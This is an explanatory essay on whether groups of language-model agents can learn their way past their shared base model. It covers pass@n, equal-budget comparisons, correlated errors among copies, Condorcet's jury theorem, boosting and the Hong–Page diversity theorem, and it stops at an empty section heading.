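# Can groups of learning AI agents improve beyond their base models?

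## The claim and the steps it depends on

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that work on a task together. The agents are usually copies of one language model with different instructions. They may divide the work, criticise each other's answers or leave notes for the next day. Some researchers expect such groups to do more than work faster than the original model. They expect the agents to learn from one another's errors until the group can do things that the model could not, with each improvement helping to produce the next.

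### How a model answers, and how training changes it

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of human writing, adjusting the weights to bring its predictions closer to what the writers wrote. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes the usual sequence as pretraining, followed by several stages of fine-tuning, which produce a finished model whose weights stay frozen.

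Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses, which the model learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning needs no example solutions. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt (by running tests on the code, say, or comparing a final number with the right one), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less. If every attempt fails, they all earn the same reward, and the algorithm has no basis for favoring one over another. This later training has grown quickly, and Genewein and colleagues report that over the last year it has started to match and overtake pretraining in computation used.

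A group's base model is the trained model from which all its members start, before any learning inside the group. (Developers also use the phrase for a network fresh from pretraining. The base model of a group of agents has normally been through the later stages too.)

A model's answers to the same prompt vary because the software running it draws each token at random, using probabilities the model computes from the text so far. Two runs can diverge at an early word and end in different solutions, one right and one wrong. So a model has a certain chance of solving a given problem, perhaps 90% for one problem and 1% for another, and that chance depends on the weights, the prompt and the problem.

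### From model to agent, and where learning can stay

On its own a model retains nothing from one request to the next and cannot act on anything. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of how agents collaborate and improve themselves, break one turn of the loop into steps. The agent receives an observation, such as a failed test. It fetches whatever in its memory bears on the matter, reasons about the two together, draws up a plan and picks an action. A tool carries out the action and returns a result. Then the agent updates its memory, which they write as

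mₜ₊₁ = ψ(mₜ, hₜ)

where mₜ is the memory at step t, hₜ is the record of what the agent observed, did and got back, and ψ is whatever rule turns the old memory and the new record into the next memory. The weights appear nowhere in this formula. An agent's memory can grow for months while the model inside it stays exactly as it was on the first day.

That leaves two places where a group can keep what it learns. One is the weights, which the group's operators can update by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on the group's own work. The other is everything outside the weights, including instructions, notes, written procedures (skill files), the tools' code and the plan for who does what. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) sorts recent systems by whether they rewrite an agent's code, workflow, tools, memory or weights.

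Qi and colleagues give examples of each. In AgentCourt, agents argue simulated legal cases against each other and build up a store of statutes, practical experience and precedents. Optima instead repeatedly retrains the model its agents share, using a reward that combines task success, low token use and readability. It achieved a 2.8-fold performance gain while using 90% fewer tokens.

People can read a note, copy it to a thousand agents or delete it. But a note helps only as far as the frozen model can use it, and agents have more trouble finding the right note as the collection grows. A change to the weights doesn't have to be looked up, and it reaches every copy of the model at once. But it is expensive to make and hard to undo, and training for a new field often erases skills from an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

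### The claim in its strongest form

Four copies of one model might, for example, maintain an airline's booking site. The planner turns customers' requests into tasks, the programmer writes the code, the tester runs it, and the reviewer reads it for faults that the tests miss. Whenever one of them finds another's mistake, it writes a note. On Monday the tester discovers that the new code books some passengers a day early when their flight crosses the international date line. It records the error, the cause and a test that would have caught it. On Tuesday all four read the note before they start work. Every month the operators also fine-tune the shared model on the work that proved correct.

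The strong claim is that after enough rounds this group will do work that independent copies of the original model could not have done with the same number of tokens, and that the improved group will gain at least as much from its next round as from its last.

Genewein and colleagues use the term "Cooperative RSI" (recursive self-improvement) for a process in which division of labour frees up resources, the group reinvests them in more members and finer specialisation, and the gains compound. They leave open whether it will matter much. They write that the specialisation in today's groups is often superficial, since it amounts to different prompts on the same generalist model.

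Others are more hopeful. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language and writing, which let knowledge build up without each person rediscovering it. They expect the next leap to come the same way, from "composing richer social systems" of people and agents. Qi and colleagues also see the field's long-term promise in groups whose abilities exceed those of any member. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) is more doubtful. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he reads the data so far as showing that extra agents add a good deal of speed but much less intelligence.

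### Six premises

The claim depends on a chain of at least six steps, though the airline example makes it look like one idea. A group can satisfy some of these steps and fail others.

1. The members err differently.
2. Useful information can pass between them at a worthwhile cost.
3. The group can detect mistakes.
4. The group keeps its corrections, and the members adopt them.
5. What the group keeps adds ability, and does not merely make existing ability more reliable.
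6. Each gain leaves the next one no harder.

If each of the four agents overlooks a given fault one time in five, and their oversights are independent, all four miss it about once in 600 cases. If they all overlook the same faults, they miss it one time in five, and the reviewer catches nothing the others missed. Copies of one model share their training and so tend to share their blind spots. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main limits on what a larger group can gain, and adds that discussion tends to pull agents towards the majority even when the minority has the right answer. Training can make the problem worse. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that when one part of a system sets the tasks and another solves them, the two can reinforce the errors they share. Without premise 1,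 the agents can no longer correct each other by judgement alone, and the group depends on outside checks, such as running the code.

Communication uses tokens that the group could have used for further attempts. He et al. argue that interaction helps only when the information it conveys is worth more than the tokens it uses. Whether it is depends on what each agent knows. The tester has run the program and seen the date come out wrong, so its message contains a fact that the programmer lacked. A reviewer that reads the same file with the same weights has much less to offer. Messages can also spread one agent's failure to the rest. If premise 2 is false, the four agents would do better to work separately and pick the best result. Any advantage they still had over a single agent would come from the extra computation.

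The later premises depend most on the group's ability to detect mistakes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from July 2026, concludes that every method it covers "lives or dies by the reliability of its improvement signal". The date-line bug is easy to check because the program either returns the right day or does not. It is harder to tell whether the planner has split a project sensibly, and the group may have only another copy's opinion to go on. Qi and colleagues warn that when one model both proposes changes and judges them, agents can settle on plausible but second-rate answers, or drop a correct judgement because a peer sounded confident. Systems that rely on a compiler's output avoid this problem. Genewein and colleagues consider the lack of good enough feedback one of the most likely reasons for self-improvement to stall. A group that cannot tell good work from bad will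 still learn, but it will also learn its errors, and the strong claim then fails from this step on.

A team can find a correction and then lose it. Many systems assemble a team for one task and discard the arrangement when the task is over, as Qi and colleagues observe. Even if the notes survive, the programmer may never open the file, or may open it and carry on as before. Keeping everything doesn't solve the problem either. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a procedure that could change only text, and kept a change only after a paired trial had confirmed a gain. It produced between 18 and 42 additional passes on sequences of skills that the agent had never trained on. A stripped-down version kept every new set of lessons. By its third generation, or round of learning, it was still improving on its training tasks, but its score on the unfamiliar ones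 had halved. That version lacked several safeguards, so the comparison doesn't establish that the missing validation step caused the drop. If premise 4 fails, the airline has a team that catches bugs well but starts each morning no better than it was the day before.

Without premise 5, the group can do only what its base model could already do on a lucky run, though it may do so more reliably. Suppose the base model handled date-line bookings correctly in one attempt out of ten, and after a month of learning the group gets them right nine times out of ten. The original model could already produce the right code, so someone with a good test could have obtained it on the first day by running the model repeatedly. Reinforcement learning may only improve reliability in this way, because it makes successful attempts more frequent and so requires that some attempt succeed first. *Trustworthy Recursive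 Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* notes that better sampling need not widen the range of problems a model can solve.

However, the boundary between greater reliability and a new ability is less sharp than it looks. If each step of a twenty-step job succeeds 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds in about one run out of eight. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the job succeeds in about four runs out of five. More reliable steps can therefore look like a new ability, especially on a job of several hundred steps, where almost never succeeding is in practice the same as never succeeding.

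Premise 6 is that gains compound, meaning that each gain makes the next at least as large for the same effort. Suppose the first month of notes lets the team complete ten more kinds of task, the second month five more, and each later month half as many as the month before. The team improves every month but never adds more than twenty kinds of task in total. This is an ordinary pattern for a learner that fixes its most common mistakes first. To avoid it, the group must also get better at learning, which does not follow from getting better at the work. For example, a programmer agent that writes cleaner code does not necessarily write more instructive notes. Several recent surveys stress this distinction. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) centrally concludes that stronger agents do not imply stronger mechanisms of improvement. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in a September survey also titled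 *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, find that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that no study has yet established reliable acceleration. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* instead predicts friction, with more loss and repetition as developers add computation and agents. Without premise 6, the claim loses its most dramatic part, but a group that improves for a year and then levels off may still have gone well past its base model.

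### Three weaker claims

Much of the evidence that people offer for the strong claim supports something else.

If the booking site needs forty pages translated, four agents can do the job in roughly a quarter of the time one would take, but none of them gets better at translating. The speed may be all that matters to a business. Genewein and colleagues think that the efficiency of present-day groups often comes from this kind of parallel work.

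Making more attempts also raises the chance that at least one succeeds. An agent that solves a problem three times out of ten will solve it at least once in four independent tries about 76% of the time, without communicating with other agents. (Researchers call this probability pass@n, for n attempts.) The successful try must still be identified. According to He and colleagues, most evaluations credit a team for beating a single agent but ignore that the team used many times more tokens, and a simple vote among independent answers explains most of the reported gain. Evaluations therefore need equal-budget comparisons, which give the independent agents as many tokens as the group.

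Finally, a team of different models has more knowledge to draw on than any one of them. If the airline had used a programmer agent from one developer and a reviewer agent from another, the reviewer might have caught faults simply because its training data covered time zones better. Such a team can outperform each of its members from the start, before any agent has learned from another. Its advantage comes from the models' earlier, separate training, and may well stay the same size for as long as the team works together.

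## What it means to exceed the base model

When a group of agents and a set of independent agents have the same budget, the group can win or lose depending on how the evaluator scores the independent agents.

### One agent, a vote and pass@n

The easiest baseline to beat is one attempt by one agent. If the agent answers a question correctly with probability p, its expected score on a test is the average of p over the questions.

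A majority vote is usually harder to beat. Several copies of the model answer separately, and the most common answer counts. Voting helps when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) points out that when most copies make the same mistake, a vote amplifies the error even though some copies had the right answer.

Pass@n gives credit for those minority answers, since one success among the n attempts is enough. An agent fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so for a single question

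pass@n = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and a test's pass@n is the average over its questions. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@n from a larger batch of attempts. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use a standard formula that gives the share of all possible sets of n attempts containing at least one success. If two attempts out of ten were right, for example, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of them miss both successes. Pass@5 is then about 78%.

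Pass@n can be much higher than the accuracy of a vote, because a right answer that appears only rarely counts toward pass@n but loses the vote. Brown and colleagues had a small Llama model attempt each of 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the best result from voting or from a model trained to score answers rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

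Pass@n is a realistic competitor when a program can check answers, because independent agents can submit whichever attempt passes. They then achieve their pass@n, to the extent that the check is reliable. Brown and colleagues raised one model's score on a set of software repairs from 15.9% to 56% this way, with 250 attempts per repair. Without such a check, pass@n is the score the agents would get if they could always recognise a right answer among their attempts, so a group can fall short of it and still be well worth using.

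### The equal-budget ladder

He and colleagues put these bars on one scale, which they call the equal-budget ladder. They start by converting a group's cost into a number of agents:

n_B = k / c₁

where k is the number of tokens the group writes on a task and c₁ is the average number that one independent agent writes. If four members write 60,000 tokens between them and an agent alone writes 12,000, the group has a budget of five agents, not four. Coordination can push this number up a long way. One of their groups of four, whose members negotiated over who should read what, used the tokens of about 21 independent agents.

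Let Y be the group's accuracy, V(n) the accuracy of a majority vote among n independent agents, and T(n) their pass@n. The levels are:

- **Level 1:** Y > V(1). The group beats one agent.
- **Level 2:** Y > V(n_B). It beats a vote among as many agents as its tokens would pay for.
- **Level 3:** Y > T(n_B). It beats their pass@n.

The group must give a single answer, while at level 3 the independent agents get credit if any of them is right. He and colleagues require each lead to pass a statistical test on the same questions and each group to clear the levels in order.

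They also prove that no rule for choosing among independent answers can exceed pass@n. Suppose n agents answer separately and a rule picks one of the answers. The rule can be a vote, a comparison of the agents' stated confidence, or a judge that reads all the reasoning. Its pick can be right only if at least one of the answers is right, and the probability of that is pass@n. So the rule's accuracy is at most pass@n, both on each question and on average over questions. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) observes that a perfect verifier picking from the same attempts scores exactly pass@n.

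A group cannot exceed pass@n just by choosing well among answers its members would have produced anyway, so He and colleagues treat level 3 as a test of interaction.

The result also shows that such a group is more likely to turn up where a single agent is usually wrong. Each additional independent agent adds no more to pass@n than the one before, so pass@n can never exceed n times the accuracy of one agent. If an agent alone is right 5% of the time, five independent agents reach at most 25%, which leaves a group plenty of room to improve. If an agent alone is right 80% of the time and is equally likely to fail on every question, five reach 99.97%, which a group can hardly improve on.

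The ladder counts tokens written but not tokens read, which favours groups whose members read one another's work. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) gave a model four candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and asked it for an answer, then had the same model solve the problem from scratch. When all four candidates were wrong, the model with candidates read 18,722 tokens on average and wrote 1,737, while the model starting from scratch read 218 and wrote 8,310. Using the candidates therefore took about a fifth as many written tokens but more than twice as many tokens in total. Counting only written tokens is defensible, because reading is cheaper per token than writing and, in a separate timing test, the call with candidates finished in a quarter of the time. But a narrow win at level 3 could disappear under another way of counting.

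### A worked example

Suppose a base model solves half the questions on a test with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.05. Each question has two possible answers, so on the hard half the model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time. One agent scores (0.8 + 0.05)/2 = 0.425 on average.

In a vote of five, the right answer needs at least three votes. It gets them on 94.2% of the easy questions and 0.1% of the hard ones, for a score of 0.472. At least one of the five is right on nearly all the easy questions and on 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% of the hard ones, so pass@5 is 0.613.

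| Independent agents | Majority vote | Pass@n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 5 | 0.472 | 0.613 |
| 25 | 0.500 | 0.861 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.997 |

A group with a budget of five agents must score above 0.425 for level 1, above 0.472 for level 2 and above 0.613 for level 3, each time by enough to rule out chance. The vote can never score above 0.5, because adding agents only makes the wrong answer on the hard half more certain. To reach level 3, a group that gets every easy question right must also solve more than 22.6% of the hard ones, whereas a single agent solves 5%.

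A group can improve its margin over pass@n by giving better answers or by using fewer tokens. He and colleagues separate the two. For a group X and a reference group R,

[Y_X − T(n_X)] − [Y_R − T(n_R)] = (Y_X − Y_R) + [T(n_R) − T(n_X)]

The first term on the right is the change in accuracy. The second is the change in pass@n that comes from a different budget.

Suppose an early version of a group scores 0.65 on the test above and uses as many tokens as ten agents. Pass@10 is 0.701, so the group falls short by 0.051. A later version scores 0.66 with the tokens of five agents. Pass@5 is 0.613, so this version is 0.047 above it and reaches level 3. The group's margin has grown by 0.098, but only 0.010 of that comes from higher accuracy. The other 0.088 comes from using fewer tokens, and at the old budget the new version would still be below pass@n. The saving is useful, but the group has hardly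 become more able. He et al. therefore say that a group reaches level 3 "through accuracy" only if it would still be above pass@n at the reference group's budget.

### Other ways to beat pass@n

He and colleagues conclude that when a group scores above pass@n, its extra correct answers must come from what its members exchanged. This follows only if the members otherwise work under the same conditions as the independent agents, because several other differences could also raise the group's score above pass@n.

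One is having more tokens to think with. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) gave two small Qwen models thirty competition problems. With a cap of about 16,000 tokens per attempt, the models were right in 10.5% and 16.2% of single attempts, and pass@64 was 40%. The cap cut off most attempts before they reached an answer. With about 65,000 tokens, single attempts succeeded 75.4% and 84.5% of the time. One long attempt was far better than 64 short ones, and it used a fraction of the total tokens and no second agent. A group whose members get several turns each might beat pass@n for the same reason.

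So a group should also be compared with a single agent that can spend the whole budget on one line of thought. Groups do not do well in this comparison. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested five group designs on questions that require linking several facts. With equal thinking tokens, the single agent matched or beat all of them unless its use of context was degraded. *PACE* (2026) pooled 96 comparisons with matched thinking tokens and found that groups scored 0.7 percentage points lower on average. Groups led by 7.7 points at a budget of 100 tokens, which was too small for either side to finish reasoning, but trailed by 2 to 3.5 points at budgets of 1,000 tokens or more.

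The last agent may also simply solve the problem again. The proof covers rules that pick an existing answer, but an agent that reads other agents' work can write a new one. When all four of Farmanfarmaian's candidates were wrong, the model reading them still found the right answer 15.5% of the time. It did better without seeing them, at 27.7%, which suggests that useful fragments in the failed solutions don't explain its success. The ladder handles this case well if the extra attempt counts towards the budget, because an agent that ignores the others' work and starts again is one more independent agent.

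A model can combine parts of different wrong answers into a correct one. Farmanfarmaian also built problems whose answer was the sum of two numbers, each of which appeared in a different wrong candidate answer. The model got 76.7% of these problems right when it read the candidates and none when it did not.

A group can also keep partial progress. If a proof has twenty steps and the model gets each step right one time in ten, a complete attempt succeeds once in 10²⁰ tries, so pass@n is practically zero for any feasible n. With a checker that can test each step, the agents can try the first step until one of them gets it right, keep it, and move on. They need about 200 step attempts on average, the work of ten full attempts. They do far better than pass@10, although no agent has become better at any step. But a single agent with the same checker could do the same, so for a fair comparison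 the independent agents must have the checker too.

The most important difference is in what the members know. In HiddenBench, one of the tests that He and colleagues use, every member sees facts that point to a wrong decision, and each also holds private facts that together point to the right one. The independent agents in the comparison each get only one member's facts, so they mostly choose wrongly and pass@n stays low. A group can beat that score just by pooling its members' facts.

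He and colleagues therefore add an agent that sees all the facts and has an equal budget. In their best-known case, four agents forward their private facts to one another. The group scored 0.959, about 0.31 above pass@n but only 0.017 above the fully informed agent (0.942). Nearly all of the margin over pass@n made up for the handicap that the test created by splitting up the facts. Such a group is still useful when the facts really are in different places, for instance because they fill more documents than one agent can read, but the result is much weaker evidence that four agents reason better than one.

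Once agents start to learn, the evaluator must also decide whose pass@n to use as the baseline. Comparing a trained group with copies of the *original* model shows whether training and interaction together have improved performance. Comparing it with separate copies of the *trained* model shows what interaction still contributes. He and colleagues report both kinds of comparison. Only the first directly addresses whether a group has exceeded its base model, and a group could pass that test even if its members no longer gained anything from each other.

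### When pass@n flatters the base model

Pass@n can also overstate the base model's ability. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Pass@k* that 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ approaches 1 as n grows whenever p is above zero, however small. On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them, their untrained model reached a perfect pass@n at 8,192 attempts.

Short answers make this worse because a model can guess them correctly by luck. Random guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@5 of 76% and a pass@16 of 99%. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@n comparisons for this reason. Guessing can also affect open questions with numerical answers. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) finds that lucky guesses can strongly inflate pass@n on a well-known mathematics competition.

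Some rare successes do come from sound reasoning, though. Brown and colleagues read 105 correctly answered solutions to school-level word problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, including most of those on problems that the model rarely solved. Their results with Pythia, a family of small early models, suggest how much the form of the answer matters. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. No Pythia model solved any programming contest problems, which require a whole program as the answer, in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training, but a program is also much harder to guess than a number.

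One remedy is to count an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is also right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines a measure that does this, CoT-Pass@K, using another model to judge the reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues tested this kind of judging by damaging 720 correct solutions. When they changed a number in the middle of the reasoning, three judge models accepted 92% to 98% of the solutions, about as many as before the change. When they changed only the final answer, acceptance fell to 18%, 34% and 71%. The judges were mostly not checking the steps, so this remedy depends on a better judge.

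Dragoi and colleagues propose measuring reliability instead, using Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the worked example, Cover@0.05 is 100% and Cover@0.5 is 50%. They prove that pass@n is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, and that the weight shifts towards τ = 0 as n grows. At n = 100, more than 99% of the weight is on thresholds below 5%. A model can therefore have a high pass@100 even if almost all its attempts fail. A group that solved the same problems nine times out of ten would be a valuable improvement, but a comparison with pass@100 could miss it entirely.

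### Three senses of "beyond"

People who say that a group has gone beyond its base model may mean any of three things.

Exceeding the base model may mean **beating its usual performance**, so that the group succeeds at tasks that one copy, or a vote among copies, usually fails. Levels 1 and 2 test this, and a group can achieve it just by being more reliable.

Exceeding the base model may mean going **beyond anything the model would produce within a realistic budget of attempts**. This claim is incomplete until someone states the budget. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) report that a base model solved none of a set of dice problems with four attempts per problem, 54% with 2,048 and all of them with 8,192. An evaluator who stopped at four would have concluded that all of them were out of reach. Even after 8,192 failures in a row, Wu and colleagues calculate, the success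 rate could still be as high as 0.00037, or about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 20,000 attempts would almost certainly produce a right answer.

Or they may mean **beyond what the model could produce at all**. No experiment of this kind can establish that. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so, as Wu and colleagues explain, every text that the generation rules permit has some chance of appearing. The rules can forbid a text, for example when the software discards the least likely tokens before each draw, but changing the settings makes the text possible again. The question also matters little in practice, because even at a billion attempts per second, the twenty-step proof would take about 3,000 years.

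Experiments can therefore address the model's usual performance and, for a stated number of attempts, its realistic reach. That number varies widely between fields. Wu and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 attempts per question when they looked for abilities that reinforcement learning might have added. Comparisons on the ladder use the group's own budget, which ranged from about four agents to 44 in He and colleagues' experiments. Reaching Level 3 can be a modest achievement when the group is small. In the worked example, the group that scored 0.66 beat the pass@n of five independent agents but would have scored below the pass@n of eight.

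## When the members' errors differ enough to cancel

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority vote can be much more reliable than the individual voters. Suppose that voters choose between two answers, that each is right with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven and 98% with 101. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less reliable.

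The improvement is fast. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give the standard bound: for p above one half, the majority is wrong with probability at most

exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

All of this depends on the voters' errors being independent, meaning that one voter's mistake on a question doesn't change the odds that the next voter makes it too.

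### How many voters a group is worth

Let r be the correlation between two voters' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* gives the variance of the share of correct votes as

p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Among m independent voters the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

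m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A hundred agents with r = 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent ones (100/50.5). A million agents would also be equivalent to about two, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) applies the formula to stock-market calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. A majority vote among three independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time. The actual majority vote was right only 59.9% of the time, about as often as one model alone.

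### Why copies of one model fail together

Separate runs of one model look independent, and on any single question they are. But some questions are hard for the model and others easy, and that alone makes the copies' errors correlate over a whole test. Fortuna and Bertalanič express the correlation as

r = Var(pₖ) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

where pₖ is the model's chance of answering question k correctly and p̄ is the average of those chances. Take the earlier example of a model that solves half the questions with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.05. The average is 0.425, the variance is 0.141, and r comes to 0.58. A hundred copies are then worth 1.7 voters, although no agent has influenced another.

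Fortuna and Bertalanič measured this for 13 open-weight models, using groups of up to 30 copies of the same model on five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Thirty copies were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent voters. Going from two copies to thirty raised the vote's accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the test. Yet the share of questions that at least one of the thirty copies got right was 5 to 20 points higher than the vote's accuracy. Making one model's answers more random didn't help. Its copies disagreed more, but the extra variety was mostly in their wrong answers.

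These were small models, and most of them had to answer before they reasoned. The two that reasoned first had less correlated errors (0.66 on average, against 0.81 for the others), and a vote among thirty copies beat a single agent by 7.2 points for one and 2.8 for the other. So how redundant copies are depends on the conditions, but even with these two models, most of the thirty votes were redundant.

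Copies also make similar choices when there is no right answer. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), when 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". Given no guidance on subject, agents in a writing workshop repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to make something impressive, over half chose to build a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler. The agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

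That last observation matters most for a group meant to learn from its members' errors. If every member makes the same mistake, the group learns little from a second report of it. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude, but still expects them to behave much more alike than people would.

### What disagreement is worth

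When agents estimate a number, there is an exact account of what their differences contribute. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published it in 1995, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. If the members' estimates are fᵢ, their average is f̄ and the true value is y, then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

When a group averages its members' answers, its squared error is the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby called ambiguity. Suppose the true value is 100 and two agents answer 95 and 125. Their squared errors are 25 and 625, which average 325. Each answer is 15 away from their mean of 110, so the disagreement is 15 squared, or 225. The difference is 100, which is the squared error of the group's answer of 110.

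Disagreement can't be negative, so the average is never worse than the typical member. But it can easily be worse than the best member, as in the example, where the better agent was off by 5 and the group by 10. More disagreement doesn't always help, because an agent that guesses wildly adds at least as much to the average error as to the disagreement, unless its mistakes offset the others'.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested averaging on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. A single agent came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 31.6% of the time, and the average of 30 copies' answers did so 33.4% of the time. About 87% of the squared error (on a logarithmic scale) came from biases that all copies of a model shared on a given question, which averaging cannot remove.

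Five models from different developers did much better. Without any learning, averaging their estimates cut the typical member's error by 26% and gave a result more accurate than the best of the five. The models were still far from independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) calculates that on such problems, 30 copies of one model are typically worth 1.08 independent estimates, and 30 draws from different models are worth 1.65.

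### Boosting: training on each other's errors

A group does not have to take its members' errors as it finds them. Boosting, a family of methods from the 1990s, trains each new learner on the cases that earlier learners got wrong. It is the clearest proof that learners trained on one another's errors can exceed every one of them. Robert Schapire showed in 1990 that a method only slightly better than guessing can become one that is almost always right. Yoav Freund and Schapire then developed a simple version, AdaBoost, which they published in full in 1997. For questions with two possible answers it works like this:

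1. Give every training example the same weight.
2. Train a learner on the weighted examples, and let ε be the total weight of those it gets wrong.
3. Raise the weight of the examples it got wrong and lower the rest, until each of the two sets has half the total.
4. Train the next learner on the new weights. After T rounds, let all the learners vote, giving each a say of ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).

With ten examples, each starts with a weight of 0.1. If the first learner gets four wrong, ε is 0.4. The weights of those four rise to 0.125 each, and the weights of the other six drop to 0.083. Under the new weights, the first learner is right exactly half the time, so the second one gains nothing by repeating it.

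Now suppose that every learner beats guessing by at least g on the weights it faces, so that ε is never above ½ − g. Freund and Schapire proved that the final vote is then wrong on at most a fraction

exp(−2g²T)

of the training examples. The proof keeps track of the total weight before each rescaling. Every round multiplies that total by 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which is at most exp(−2g²). But an example that the final vote gets wrong has been missed by learners with at least half the say, so it still has at least the weight it started with. As the total shrinks, it has room for fewer and fewer such examples.

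With g = 0.1 and T = 200, the bound is exp(−4), or 1.8%, although each learner may be right on only 60% of its weighted cases. The jury theorem gives the same bound for 200 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. Boosting reaches it without assuming independence, because the reweighting forces later learners to differ from earlier ones on the cases the earlier ones got wrong. Besides being more reliable, a weighted vote of simple rules can draw distinctions that no single rule among them can.

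The guarantee has two conditions that groups of language models often fail to meet. One is true labels, which boosting needs to identify the examples to emphasise. The airline group has them for booking dates but not for project plans. If another copy of the model supplies the labels, its mistakes are especially harmful, because boosting puts more and more weight on examples where the learners are marked wrong only because the label is wrong.

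The other condition is that some learner must reliably beat guessing on the remaining cases. If all available learners miss the same cases, the weight on those cases grows until no learner beats guessing, and the procedure stalls. Reweighting a frozen model's past failures doesn't change the model, so new instructions, notes or separate fine-tuning would have to produce a member that handles those cases. The 1.8% applies to the training examples. For a similar result on new cases, the learners must be simple enough, relative to the number of examples, that they haven't just memorised them.

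### Diversity against ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim in 2004, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, agents search for the highest of many values arranged in a circle. Each agent has a short list of step sizes. It checks the positions those distances ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps reaches one. In a team, the next agent starts where the last one stopped. In simulations, teams of randomly chosen agents did better on average than teams of the best individual agents, which tended to have similar lists and to stop in the same places.

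They also proved a theorem, which assumes that no agent always finds the highest value alone, and that wherever the search gets stuck short of it, some type of agent can make progress. In a very large pool of agents drawn at random, with repeats allowed, the top performers will all be copies of the single best type, so as a team they get stuck wherever one of them would. A large enough random team almost certainly includes every type, so it never gets stuck.

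In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is trivial because it compares a team of clones with a team that the assumptions guarantee will succeed. She also found that the published statement lacked a necessary condition, and she attributed the simulation results to the benefits of randomness. Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that the missing condition is easy to add and that a theorem can be simple to prove and still be instructive. In 2019 Daniel Singer used further simulations to argue that the variety of the agents' methods does explain the simulation results.

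Thompson was right that the theorem's result depends mostly on its assumptions. But her complaint about clones is weaker for AI groups than for human committees, because many AI groups are made up of copies of the same model. The theorem assumes that whenever one member gets stuck, another can make progress, which is still an open question for these groups. It also assumes that every agent sees the true value of each solution it checks, so a team always knows whether it has improved, but groups of language models often have no way to check this.

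### Whether roles make copies different

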